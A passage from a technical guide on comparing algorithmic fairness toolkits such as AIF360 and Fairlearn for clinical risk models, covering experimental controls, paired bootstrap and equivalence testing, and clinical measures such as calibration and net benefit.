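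Aequitas has a related method. An example on its GitHub page flags the 10% of people with the highest scores overall, with thresholds that equalize false positive rates between groups. Like OxonFair, Aequitas sets these thresholds on validation data. All post-processing comparisons need a validation set of patients who were not used to train the base model or test the result.

### Methods that replace the base model

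Adversarial debiasing trains two neural networks. The first is trained to predict the outcome well and to make the second, which predicts the patient's group, fail. For equalized odds, the second network also receives the true outcome, so it can succeed only by finding differences between groups among patients who died or among those who survived.

Neither Fairlearn nor AIF360 can apply this method to a hospital's existing model. Fairlearn's version accepts user-built neural networks written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. A comparison would need the same network design, learning rate and number of training rounds in both packages.

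AIF360 offers prejudice remover, a form of logistic regression with a user-set penalty for predictions that carry information about the patient's group. Bellamy and colleagues note that an earlier package, Fairness Comparison, included this method, so researchers could compare the two implementations if they confirm that they were written independently.

These methods make before-and-after results hard to interpret. If a hospital replaces a decision-tree model with an adversarial network and the gap between groups shrinks, the new type of model may be responsible rather than the adversary. Researchers should also train the same network without the adversary, or the same logistic regression with the fairness penalty set to zero, and use that as the baseline.

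FairGBM, which Jesus and colleagues include in Aequitas Flow, also needs a matching baseline. It trains its own boosted decision trees under a fairness constraint, so the right comparison is an ordinary boosted-tree model with the same settings.

### AIF360's two interfaces

AIF360 has two interfaces, an older one built around its own dataset objects and a newer one that follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. AIF360's *Getting Started* says that the two may give slightly different results "due to the implementations but both are valid". It recommends the newer interface and says that all future development will focus on it.

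AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* calls the newer interface "functionally equivalent" to the older one, although it notes that some functions are still missing. The reweighing example shows that this description can mislead, because with more than two groups, one interface can weight a death above 1 while the other weights the same death below 1. A paper that reports only "AIF360 version 0.6.1" does not identify which interface was used.

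Researchers could also use the two interfaces for an easy first test of implementation differences, running the same method through both on one clinical cohort without having to reconcile two packages' definitions. Exponentiated gradient would be a poor choice because both interfaces run the same Fairlearn code.

Other packages in turn use code from AIF360. Lale, a Python library for building machine-learning pipelines, describes its fairness operators as wrappers for AIF360's. According to Orange Data Mining's *fairness, equal odds postprocessing*, the visual analysis program uses AIF360's algorithm. The R version of AIF360 lists a function for loading the AIF360 library under *Global functions*. If a hospital got the same result from all of these packages, it would have tested the same code several times.

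### Which methods can be matched

Equalized odds post-processing offers the best test of an implementation difference, because AIF360 and Fairlearn have separate code, can use the same trained model and should reach the same probabilities. The other methods give less information or need more preparation:

| Method | Where it is available | Can researchers match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | AIF360, both interfaces | Yes, against their own calculation, with the same groups |
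| Equalized odds post-processing | AIF360, Fairlearn, Holistic AI, mlr3fairness | Yes, for two groups, with flags as input and balanced accuracy as the objective |
| Learned fair representations | AIF360, Fairlearn | Probably, with the same prototypes and priorities |
| Adversarial debiasing | AIF360, Fairlearn | Partly, with identical networks and training |
| Exponentiated gradient and grid search | Fairlearn, and AIF360 through Fairlearn | Only as a test of AIF360's wrapper |
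| Fixed thresholds for each group | OxonFair, Aequitas | Partly, if both constrain the same measure |
| Reject option classification | AIF360, Themis-ML | Not among the three main toolkits |
| Prejudice remover | AIF360, Fairness Comparison | Not among the three main toolkits |
| Disparate impact remover and CorrelationRemover | AIF360 and Fairlearn respectively | No, because they are different methods |

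## Separating toolkit differences from tuning and chance

Suppose a team uses AIF360 and Fairlearn to run equalized odds post-processing, the method researchers can match most closely between the two, on one frozen cohort. Fairlearn's version leaves a gap in true positive rates three percentage points smaller than AIF360's. The difference could come from the software, from a setting the team tuned more carefully in one package, or from which patients happened to land in the test set. To find the cause, the team has to change one factor at a time and know how much the results vary when nothing important changes.

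### One factor at a time

| Factor changed | What a difference in results shows |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Background variation, with the same software and method |
| Toolkit | An implementation difference |
| Method, within one toolkit | The effect of the method |
| Base model | Whether the finding depends on the type of model |
| Measure, on saved predictions | The effect of the definition alone |
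| Cohort | Whether the finding holds for other patients |

If AIF360's results differ by three points between seeds, a three-point difference from Fairlearn is no evidence of an implementation difference. Setting the same seed in both packages does not help, because they draw random numbers in different orders. The team should run each package with many seeds and compare the averages and the spread.

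Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, two packages might treat tied risk scores differently. That would matter for a small decision tree, which gives many patients the same score, but hardly at all for logistic regression. The team should therefore repeat the toolkit comparison with at least two base models and two cohorts. Two toolkits, two base models, two cohorts, 20 data splits and five seeds make 800 runs, which is manageable for logistic regression but would take a lot of compute for large neural networks.

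Each toolkit should return only its predictions for each patient, and one outside program should score them all. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of this kind, runs 10 mitigation methods from six packages, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas, through one pipeline and scores them with one evaluator.

A shared evaluator can still favor some methods. ABCFair's evaluator takes its definition of a fairness violation from fairret, a package by the same three researchers, and two of the 10 methods also come from fairret. Those two may have an advantage because their training penalizes the kind of violation that the evaluator measures. Each method in ABCFair comes from only one package, so the benchmark compares methods but cannot reveal differences between packages' implementations of the same method.

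### A comparison that changed everything at once

In *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models*, Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb (2024) compared Fairlearn and AIF360 on two tasks. An image model sorted photographs of faces into four age groups. A text model used medical reviews of insurance appeals in California to predict whether a patient needed urgent treatment. The researchers applied four methods from Fairlearn and six from AIF360, and judged each package mainly by its own measures.

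| | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Image model, accuracy before mitigation | 66% | 70.5% |
| Largest disparity before mitigation | 55% (demographic parity difference) | 58.6% (Theil index) |
| After the best single method | 3.5%, with 18% accuracy | 47.1%, with 70.9% accuracy |
| Text model, accuracy before mitigation | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Largest disparity before mitigation | 27.4% (demographic parity difference) | 19.8% (statistical parity difference) |
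| After the best single method | 21.4%, with 95.4% accuracy | 19.7%, with 97.2% accuracy |

It is unclear why Fairlearn seems to remove 94% of the disparity on the images and AIF360 only 20%, because the base models, methods and measures all differ. The Theil index, for example, measures inequality between individuals and has no fixed relation to a gap in selection rates. Fairlearn's best result also came from a model that was right 18% of the time, worse than picking one of the four age groups at random.

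The text results are more puzzling because the starting disparities differ by 7.6 points, even though both packages apparently started from the same model and both measures compare selection rates. That gap is larger than the six points that Fairlearn's best method removed. Rashed and colleagues do not explain it in their discussion of the results. The packages' different handling of the age groups may be responsible. The team could have checked this by saving both sets of predictions and scoring them with one program.

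Differences are easier to explain when only one factor changes. *RISED* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating clinical decision tools, compares Fairlearn 0.13 with the framework's own check on the same model. Fairlearn gave an AUROC gap of 0.031 between groups, and the framework's check gave 0.059. However, the Fairlearn figure covered only race, while the other also covered sex, age and insurance.

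### Repeated runs

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues tested how much fairness varies when the training setup stays the same. They trained each of 22 mitigation techniques and five baselines for image recognition 16 times with the same data, settings, software, hardware and seed. The results still varied because of parallel processing and numerical rounding in the software. With one technique, the gender gap on a demographic parity measure ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%.

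Such variation can reverse a conclusion. In 14 of 154 comparisons, a mitigation technique was less fair than its baseline on average, but at least one of its runs looked fairer than one of the baseline's. A team that trained each model once could have reported an improvement that did not exist. Qian and colleagues also found that only 11 of 32 papers on fairness in deep learning used repeated identical runs.

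The study is five years old and covers only neural networks trained on images. Results from simpler methods can vary much less between seeds. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 20 runs, each with a different seed, of a post-processing pipeline for an early-warning system on about 42,000 predictions. Correcting for residency changed 706 predictions in every run. Correcting for age changed 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. A short pilot can show how many seeds a method needs.

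The choice of training and test patients often matters more than the seed, especially in small datasets. For the Fair Fairness Benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, trained ordinary models 10 times with different splits and seeds. The table shows the averages and standard deviations for gender:

| Dataset | People | Accuracy | Departure from equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 75.4% ± 2.0 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
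| Adult (US census income) | 45,222 | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| ACS income (newer US survey) | 195,665 | 82.3% ± 0.1 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |

In the German data, the measured disparity could be severe in one split and almost absent in the next, although accuracy barely changed. Many hospital cohorts are closer in size to the German dataset than to the survey. A team should therefore check that the base model's disparity is stable across splits before testing any mitigation method. If it is not, a method may appear to work only because the gap measured before mitigation happened to be large.

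*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) ran every method 20 times on each task, with a new random split of 70% training and 30% test data each time. This is a reasonable design, and a toolkit comparison should use the same 20 splits for both packages.

### Tuning

The Fair Fairness Benchmark was the largest test of its kind when it appeared in 2024, with 45,079 runs on 14 main datasets. It covered seven in-processing methods, and Han and colleagues concluded that HSIC gave the best overall balance of fairness and performance. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the protected attribute. They tried many strengths for each method's fairness penalty but kept other training settings, such as the learning rate, the same for every method on a given dataset.

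HSIC's lead depended on those settings. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reran the benchmark's code with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size. On the Adult data, two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some combinations. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to train properly, while two that had looked mediocre scored well on fairness. When each method used its best settings, several were competitive on almost every dataset.

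Identical settings do not make a comparison fair, because they may suit one method better. Each method should instead be tuned with the same number of trials, search procedure, validation patients and rule for choosing among trials. One external tuner should handle both packages, since neither has its own. The team should also say whether it is limiting trials or hours. On one large census dataset, Ganesh and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to train HSIC and seven to train a simpler method, so equal hours would have given the simpler method about one and a half times as many trials.

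The base model needs the same tuning budget as the mitigation methods. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven image datasets, two of them of skin disease. Many of the specialized fairness methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model, although a combination of data-augmentation techniques did. Tan and colleagues criticize both the Fair Fairness Benchmark and ABCFair for tuning too little. Their evidence comes from images, so their findings may not hold for tables of hospital records. Even so, beating only an untuned base model is weak evidence that a mitigation method works.

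Rankings of post-processing methods are also unstable. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) covers threshold optimization and calibrated equalized odds. Neither was consistently robust, and each did better in different test cases.

Running both packages with their default settings would show the results a hurried analyst would get, but it would not show whether the implementations differ, because the defaults may specify different objectives.

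### Other controls

Both packages should start from the same trained base model or, if the method retrains the model, from the same model type and tuning. Data preparation must also match. Han and colleagues found that five papers reported accuracies from about 68% to 85% on the Adult data, and they attribute such differences to how each team prepared and split the data.

Methods also need equal access to the protected attribute. A post-processing method that uses each patient's race at prediction time has information that exponentiated gradient may lack. ABCFair, by Defrance and colleagues, lets users include the attribute among the model's inputs or withhold it. A hospital that cannot use race in live predictions should exclude methods that need it, even if they score well.

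Toolkits can rank differently depending on whether the evaluation uses scores or yes-or-no decisions. ABCFair includes Error Parity, a post-processing package that sets thresholds for each group. On a task about public health insurance, the model without mitigation had an AUROC of 81.2% and an accuracy of 78.8%. With two groups and a demographic parity limit, Error Parity had an AUROC of about 70%, but its accuracy was about the same as the unmitigated model's. Error Parity is designed to produce yes-or-no decisions, whereas AUROC is a measure for scores. A toolkit comparison should therefore evaluate the output clinicians will see, at a cut-off the team has fixed in advance.

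The test set should have the hospital's natural mix of patients. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), researchers moved eight mitigation methods based on large language models from a balanced test set to a random one. The average statistical parity difference rose by 138%, and two measures based on error rates rose by 50% and 36%. If one toolkit's example code balances the test data and the other's does not, the first will probably look fairer.

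Pinning software versions removes one source of variation, but Qian and colleagues still saw differences with identical software. The team should run both packages on the same hardware and record its details. If the packages need conflicting versions of a shared library, the team can train the base model once and load its saved scores into a separate installation of each package.

Failed runs should be counted as results. Rashed and colleagues found that Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method did not work with their TensorFlow models, and that learned fair representations needed too much computing power for a local machine. Failures can also bias an average. If a toolkit crashes on four of 20 splits because a small group has too few deaths in them, its average over the other 16 leaves out the hardest splits. The team should report the number of failures, compare the toolkits on the splits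 that both completed, and then repeat the analysis using the base model's predictions for each failed run, since a hospital would probably use those if the toolkit failed.

### Curves instead of single points

Most in-processing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness. Suppose one package leaves a fairness gap of 0.04 with 84% accuracy, and another leaves a gap of 0.06 with 86% accuracy. The methods may be equally good but set to different strengths. To find out, the team should run each package at perhaps 10 strengths, plot fairness against performance, and drop any result that is worse on both measures than another result from the same package. The remaining points form the package's Pareto front, the best trade-offs it achieved.

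One package is clearly better only if its front lies above the other's across the range the hospital would accept. If the fronts cross, which package is better depends on how large a gap the hospital will tolerate. The team should choose the points on the validation patients and then measure them on the test patients, because picking the best of many test results favors points that scored well by chance.

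Defrance and colleagues summarize the curves in a table. For each limit on the fairness violation, they report the best performance among the settings that meet it, or a dash if none does. Pre-processing methods often failed to meet the strictest limits at any strength.

When deaths are rare, sensitivity at a fixed number of false alarms would be a more useful measure of performance than accuracy. Performance also depends on the quality of the outcome labels. ABCFair includes data on 856 students, labeled with both people's guesses about how the students would do and the students' actual results. As models trained on the guesses became fairer, their accuracy fell when judged against the guesses but rose when judged against the actual results.

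Equalized odds post-processing usually gives a single point in each package, because neither version has a setting for partial correction. The team can compare those points directly if it allows for chance.

### Sampling error

In the audit example, the model flagged 10 of the 20 patients in group C who died, a true positive rate of 0.50. With so few deaths, the rate is very uncertain. The usual approximation for the standard error of a proportion p among n patients is

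SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the rate is 0.50 ± 0.22, or anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72.

| Group | Deaths | True positive rate | Gap from group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | – |
| B | 150 | 0.60 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| C | 20 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.20 ± 0.22 |

Group C has the larger gap, but the evidence for it is weaker because its interval includes zero. This result does not show that the model is fair to group C. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would require about 384 deaths, or more than 3,800 patients at the group's 10% death rate.

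Measures that report the largest gap between groups, such as Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, also cannot fall below zero, so random error makes even a perfectly fair model look somewhat unfair. This effect grows with the number of small groups.

### A paired bootstrap for two toolkits

A comparison of two toolkits can be much more precise than either toolkit's own results, because both are tested on the same patients. If the test set happens to contain many deaths that are hard to predict, both will miss more deaths, and the effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

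Suppose that, after mitigation, toolkit 1 flags 100 of group B's 150 deaths and toolkit 2 flags 97. They agree on most patients, but six deaths have a flag only from toolkit 1 and three have one only from toolkit 2. The true positive rates differ by 3/150, or 0.02. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement and n is the number of deaths, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(9 − 9/150) / 150 = 0.020.

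The difference is therefore 0.02 ± 0.04. An analyst who treated the two results as coming from separate patients would get 0.02 ± 0.11.

This formula works for one rate in one group. For gaps, ratios and more complicated measures, a paired bootstrap does the same job:

1. Put each test patient in one row, with the outcome, the group and both toolkits' flags.
2. Draw patients at random from each group, with replacement, until every group has its original size. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all. A patient with several stays brings all of them.
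3. Calculate the fairness measure for each toolkit on the drawn patients and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Keeping both flags in the same row creates the pairing. If a method changes flags at random, the team should also run it many times on the same patients and average the results, so that the comparison does not depend on a single random draw.

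This bootstrap captures only the variation from the choice of test patients. To include variation from training, the team has to refit both toolkits on each of the repeated splits and measure how the difference varies. The splits share many patients, so an ordinary t-test that treats 20 splits as 20 independent studies will give intervals that are too narrow. The bootstrap also cannot add information about a group with 20 deaths, because it only resamples those 20.

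### Many comparisons and equivalence

Three toolkits make three pairs, so with four measures and five group comparisons, a team would run 60 tests. If the toolkits were identical, about three tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by 60 and requires a p-value below 0.0008 for every test. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. An even better option is for the team to name one main comparison before it starts, such as the gap in true positive rates between groups A and B, and label the rest exploratory.

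A non-significant difference does not show that two toolkits are equivalent, since a small study may miss a real difference. To claim equivalence, the team has to set a margin in advance, defined as the largest difference that would not matter to patients. The toolkits count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

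Suppose clinicians choose a margin of 0.05, which is between seven and eight of group B's 150 deaths, though they might well choose a stricter one. The 90% interval in the example above runs from −0.013 to 0.053. It includes zero and extends just past the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With four times as many deaths and the same pattern of disagreement, the interval would run from 0.004 to 0.036. The team could then conclude that the toolkits differ slightly but are equivalent for this purpose.

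Two toolkits can have equivalent rates and still disagree about individual patients. The two in the example differ by three flags overall but disagree about nine patients. Ganesh and colleagues measured something similar, the share of people whose prediction changes across a set of models with similar accuracy. On the Adult data, that share was 17% for ordinary models and between 28% and 47% for the seven mitigation methods. A toolkit comparison should report the share of patients whom the toolkits flag differently, separately for those who died and those who survived.

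### What to report

*BiMi Sheets* (2025) offers a standard format for describing a mitigation method, including the type of fairness it targets, its use cases and its performance on them. The format also sorts methods into those that can guarantee that a model meets a fairness constraint, those that let the user tune the strength of the correction, and those that do neither. Prejudice remover would belong in the second category. Reweighing would belong in the third, because its weights follow directly from the data. Any guarantee should also come with a note on whether it covers new patients or only the training data.

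*BiMi Sheets* also cites evidence that the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets are unsuitable for benchmarking mitigation methods. The Fair Fairness Benchmark and the follow-up by Ganesh and colleagues use all three, which is another reason not to apply their rankings to hospitals.

A sheet describes a method, so a toolkit comparison also needs a record of the experiment:

- the main comparison, the equivalence margin and the correction for multiple tests, with the date on which the team fixed them
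- the base model, and whether each method kept it or retrained it
- the settings that the team searched, the number of trials and the rule for choosing among them
- when each method used the protected attribute
- the splits, the seeds, the hardware and the version of every package
- the number of runs that the team started, completed and lost, with the reasons
- each group's confusion matrix, where the data's access terms allow it, and the confidence interval for each difference between toolkits
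- the share of patients on whom the toolkits disagree

The most useful addition would be a file of each patient's predictions, which would let other researchers apply any measure without repeating the runs. A team using MIMIC would share the file through PhysioNet rather than publicly.

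## Checking whether mitigation helps patients

A toolkit can rank first in a well-controlled comparison and still leave patients worse off, because mitigation can close the gap between two groups by making the model worse for one group or better for the other. In the audit example, the model flags 70% of the patients who died in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering group A's rate to 60% would make the model miss 40 more of that group's 400 deaths without helping anyone in group B. Raising group B's rate to 70% would find 15 more of that group's 150 deaths. Both changes reduce the difference to zero, so a benchmark that ranks toolkits by the difference alone would give both the same score.

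In the audit example, AIF360's equalized odds method levels down by lowering group A's true positive rate. The hospital could catch this with a minimum standard. If it required a true positive rate of at least 65% in every group, the original model would fail in group B, and the model adjusted for fairness would fail in both groups.

### Smaller gaps in opioid treatment

The most detailed recent clinical example is *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, by Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026). They used US records of 366,825 episodes of outpatient medication treatment for opioid addiction that ended between 2015 and 2019. The models predicted whether a patient would drop out early, which happened in 54% of episodes, and whether treatment would last more than 180 days, which happened in 39%. A clinic could use such predictions to decide who gets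 reminders, counseling or help with transport.

Wang and colleagues trained four types of model and averaged the results over 10 runs. The models were only moderately accurate, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers then applied reweighing, exponentiated gradient and a threshold optimizer, using Fairlearn or AIF360. They do not say which package ran which method, so readers cannot use the results to compare the packages.

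Before mitigation, the models wrongly predicted early dropout far more often for Black patients than for White patients. The table shows the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points:

| Model | Before | Reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Threshold optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
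| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not run | 19.9 |

By this measure, mitigation clearly succeeded in almost every case, but Wang and colleagues found that the gaps often shrank because error rates rose in at least one group. The threshold optimizer, for example, reduced false positives for Black patients and increased them for White patients. In some cases, the false positive rate rose in both groups while the gap between them narrowed.

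The published gaps and ratios for logistic regression imply that the false positive rate before mitigation was about 35% for White patients and 65% for Black patients. After threshold optimization, it was roughly 50% for both. White patients account for 84% of the episodes, so the false positive rate for the two groups together would have risen from about 40% to about 50%.

Whether the gap in false positives is harmful depends on what a flag leads to. The original logistic regression model also flagged about 82% of the Black patients who dropped out, compared with 57% of the White patients who did. If a flag brings a helpful phone call, White patients missed out, but if it brings closer monitoring or stigma, Black patients carried more of the burden.

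Some results were more encouraging. For the gradient-boosted model, mitigation lowered the average false positive rate across combined groups, such as older Black patients, and narrowed the gaps between those groups. Patterns of unfairness were similar in records from 2020 to 2023.

The results for age are harder to interpret. Reweighing widened the false positive gap between patients over 55 and younger patients from 5.3 to 7.5 points in the gradient-boosted model and from 4.4 to 7.4 in the neural network, although the paper's text describes both changes as reductions. When Wang and colleagues compared three age groups using a ratio, reweighing appeared to improve fairness in both models.

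The threshold optimizer's failure on the neural network also matters for comparing toolkits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for changing the cut-off to have much effect. That may not be the full explanation, because the method can randomize its decisions, so it should be able to close the gap on the data used to fit it whatever the scores are. Overfitting or a software setting could also be responsible.

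### Earlier evidence from three databases

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) is the main earlier study. It covered 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million from a US insurance database and 26,170 from MIMIC-III. The outcomes included death, long stays and readmission within 30 days, and the protected attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age. Not every database had every outcome and attribute, which left 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

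For each combination, Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks with an added penalty for differences between groups' risk scores:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness.

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The experiments covered 10 values of λ and six versions of the fairness penalty, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. They used the researchers' own code rather than AIF360 or Fairlearn.

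With few exceptions, stronger penalties for equal opportunity or equalized odds made predictions worse in every group. Calibration within groups also usually worsened. Without a penalty, the models were fairly well calibrated in each group, even when they ranked patients much better in some groups than in others. For readmission at Stanford, for example, AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients in the "Other" category.

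Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. In the readmission model, one raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69 for Black patients, the group that most needed better predictions. Some did little harm, and others sharply reduced performance for everyone. One penalty for equal opportunity between women and men moved the model further from equal opportunity.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties may exaggerate the harm from enforcing fairness, compared with methods that set an explicit limit on unfairness, such as exponentiated gradient. The opioid study partly addresses this concern. It tested exponentiated gradient and two other toolkit methods and still found higher error rates in some groups, though it also shows that the harm does not always occur.

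*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022 and found that 85% reported an effective reduction in bias. This need not contradict the two earlier studies, because all 35 measured success by group fairness measures, many of which also improve when a method levels down. None tested a mitigation method in real clinical use.

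### What a clinical benchmark should measure

A benchmark should first report each group's true and false positive rates before and after mitigation, with the number of patients used to calculate each rate. These rates show which groups' results improved or worsened. The team can then set a limit on how much any group's results may worsen, and reject a method that exceeds it, even if the method leaves only a small gap between groups.

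The second addition is calibration by group. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) reviewed 272 studies and found that only nine assessed it. The simplest test compares each group's average predicted risk with its actual outcome rate. A plot of predicted against observed risk can also reveal errors that cancel out in the average, such as overestimating low risks and underestimating high ones.

Pfohl and colleagues summarize such a plot by fitting a curve of observed risk for each group and averaging the squared distance between the curve and the predictions. They also report a signed version, which shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

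Checking calibration is most useful for methods that change the scores. Reweighing, for example, can lower predicted risks in the group with more deaths, and a calibration plot would show this. AIF360's equalized odds method changes only the flags, so the scores stay as well calibrated as before even if the flags become much less useful. For methods like this, the benchmark should also report how many flagged and unflagged patients in each group had the outcome.

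The third addition is net benefit, which combines the two kinds of error according to how much each matters:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold, the level of risk at which treating and not treating seem equally good. A threshold of 20% gives t/(1 − t) = 0.25, so correctly predicting one death offsets four false alarms. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes net benefit in its guidance on medical models.

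With a 20% threshold, the audit example gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | (280 − 360 × 0.25) / 4,000 = 0.048 | (90 − 119 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.060 |
| After equalized odds post-processing | (240 − 504 × 0.25) / 4,000 = 0.029 | 0.060 |

The method closes both gaps in error rates, but group A loses 40% of its net benefit and group B gains nothing. Group A would still lose net benefit at a different threshold, because it has both fewer true positives and more false positives.

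The calculation can also help a team judge a method that levels up. If a lower cut-off flagged 15 more patients in group B who went on to die, the change would be worthwhile as long as it added fewer than 60 false alarms. When clinicians disagree about the threshold, the team can plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds.

Net benefit is less suitable for comparing one group with another. Group B has the higher value in the table even though the model is less accurate for it, because more of its patients die and there are more deaths to find. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that accounts for this:

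subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit.

In this formula, p is the share of the group that has the outcome, and λ is now the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). If treatment prevented half of the deaths, the scores before mitigation would be 0.924 for group A and 0.880 for group B, which correctly shows group B as worse off.

After equalized odds post-processing, group A's score would fall to 0.914 and group B's would stay the same. The gap would shrink, so an analyst who looks only at the difference would count leveling down as an improvement, even with this measure. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend trying to raise the score of the worst-off group instead.

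A test of the idea used data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large volunteer study, and a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle program. A model that included ethnicity improved the score in every ethnic group compared with referring nobody. It also narrowed the gap between White and Asian people, the best-off and worst-off groups, from 421 to 373 points per 10,000 people. Referring a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 points but made both groups worse off.

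The same study shows why calibration and net benefit should be assessed together. Without ethnicity as a predictor, the model underestimated risk in Asian people and missed more of those who later developed diabetes. The score for Asian people was 32 points lower than with the model that included ethnicity.

Existing toolkits are enough for all of these measures. Fairlearn's MetricFrame can calculate net benefit by group if the user supplies the formula, and any package that reports a confusion matrix provides the counts.

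### Matching the measure to the use

A benchmark also has to specify what the model is for. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) base the choice of fairness measure on the intended clinical use and the type of disparity, and they focus on calibration.

In screening, where missed cases usually matter most, the threshold is often very low. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used 1.5% for lung cancer scans, the level used in UK and US screening programs. At that threshold, one detected cancer is worth about 66 unnecessary scans. A toolkit that avoided a few false alarms but missed one more cancer would lower net benefit, even if it improved accuracy.

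Triage staff act on the label they see, so they need to know what it means for each patient. Gao and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 model that decides who gets priority for intensive care. If its positive predictive value is equal across groups, patients labeled high-risk are equally likely to develop severe complications in every group. The negative predictive value is the same check for patients labeled low-risk. If a model's alerts are less reliable for one group, doctors may learn to ignore them for that group.

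A scarce service adds another constraint, because giving one patient a place means another goes without. The hospital should compare toolkits at the number of places it has. A method that closes a gap by flagging twice as many people doesn't help if the clinic can't see them all.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested this with lung cancer screening for 480,488 people, assuming only 3% could have a scan. They varied the risk thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the best available trade-offs, the score for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 points per 10,000 people, while the overall score varied by only 0.8. Giving priority to the most deprived group therefore had little effect on the overall score, though people who lost a scan as a result might not consider the effect small.

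### Matos and colleagues' review of fairness measures

The largest critical review of fairness measures for clinical prediction appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to Monnerat's *63 Ways to Measure Clinical AI Fairness*, the review identified 63 measures, of which 33 depend on a decision threshold and 19 were designed for health care. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures whether decisions help or harm patients.

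The preprint, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, has slightly lower totals and sets out the reasoning in full. The team searched five databases for work published from 2014 to October 2024, and sorted the measures into those they recommend under certain conditions, those to use with caution and those they advise against:

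| Measure | Advice in the preprint |
|---|---|
| Difference in AUROC | Recommended if paired with a measure of calibration |
| Differences in calibration | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group and a measure of how well the model ranks patients |
| Differences in true and false positive rates | Use with caution, and report both |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution, and only if the groups should have the same risk |
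| Equalized odds and average odds difference | Inadvisable |
| Difference in overall accuracy | Inadvisable |

This advice rules out the best-known summary measures in both AIF360 and Fairlearn. Matos and colleagues object that combining true and false positive rates in one number makes the result hard to interpret and adds little to reporting them separately. In the audit example, the combined measures gave −0.03 or 0.10 for the same errors, which supports their objection. They object to the summary, though, and a hospital may still have good reason to want both error rates to be similar.

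The review argues more broadly that fairness should mean a minimum acceptable performance for every group. A gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60, although both gaps are 0.10. The review does not specify the minimum, which would depend on the disease and the treatment. A minimum is also hard to check in a group with very few cases.

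The ratings are the team's qualitative judgments, not the results of tests on patient data. Matos and colleagues also say subgroup net benefit needs more empirical evaluation, so it is not a proven standard, even though it is the only measure of clinical utility.

### Why equal rates can still matter

The strongest argument for parity measures is that recorded outcomes can be biased. Error rates, calibration and net benefit are all calculated as if those outcomes were correct. In the earlier sepsis example, a model worked equally well in two groups of 1,000 patients, but doctors missed 40% of the cases in group B. With a 20% threshold, the measured net benefit would be 0.058 in group A and 0.018 in group B, although the true value is 0.058 in both. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the diagnoses, and it would correctly show no disparity because the model flags 17% of each group.

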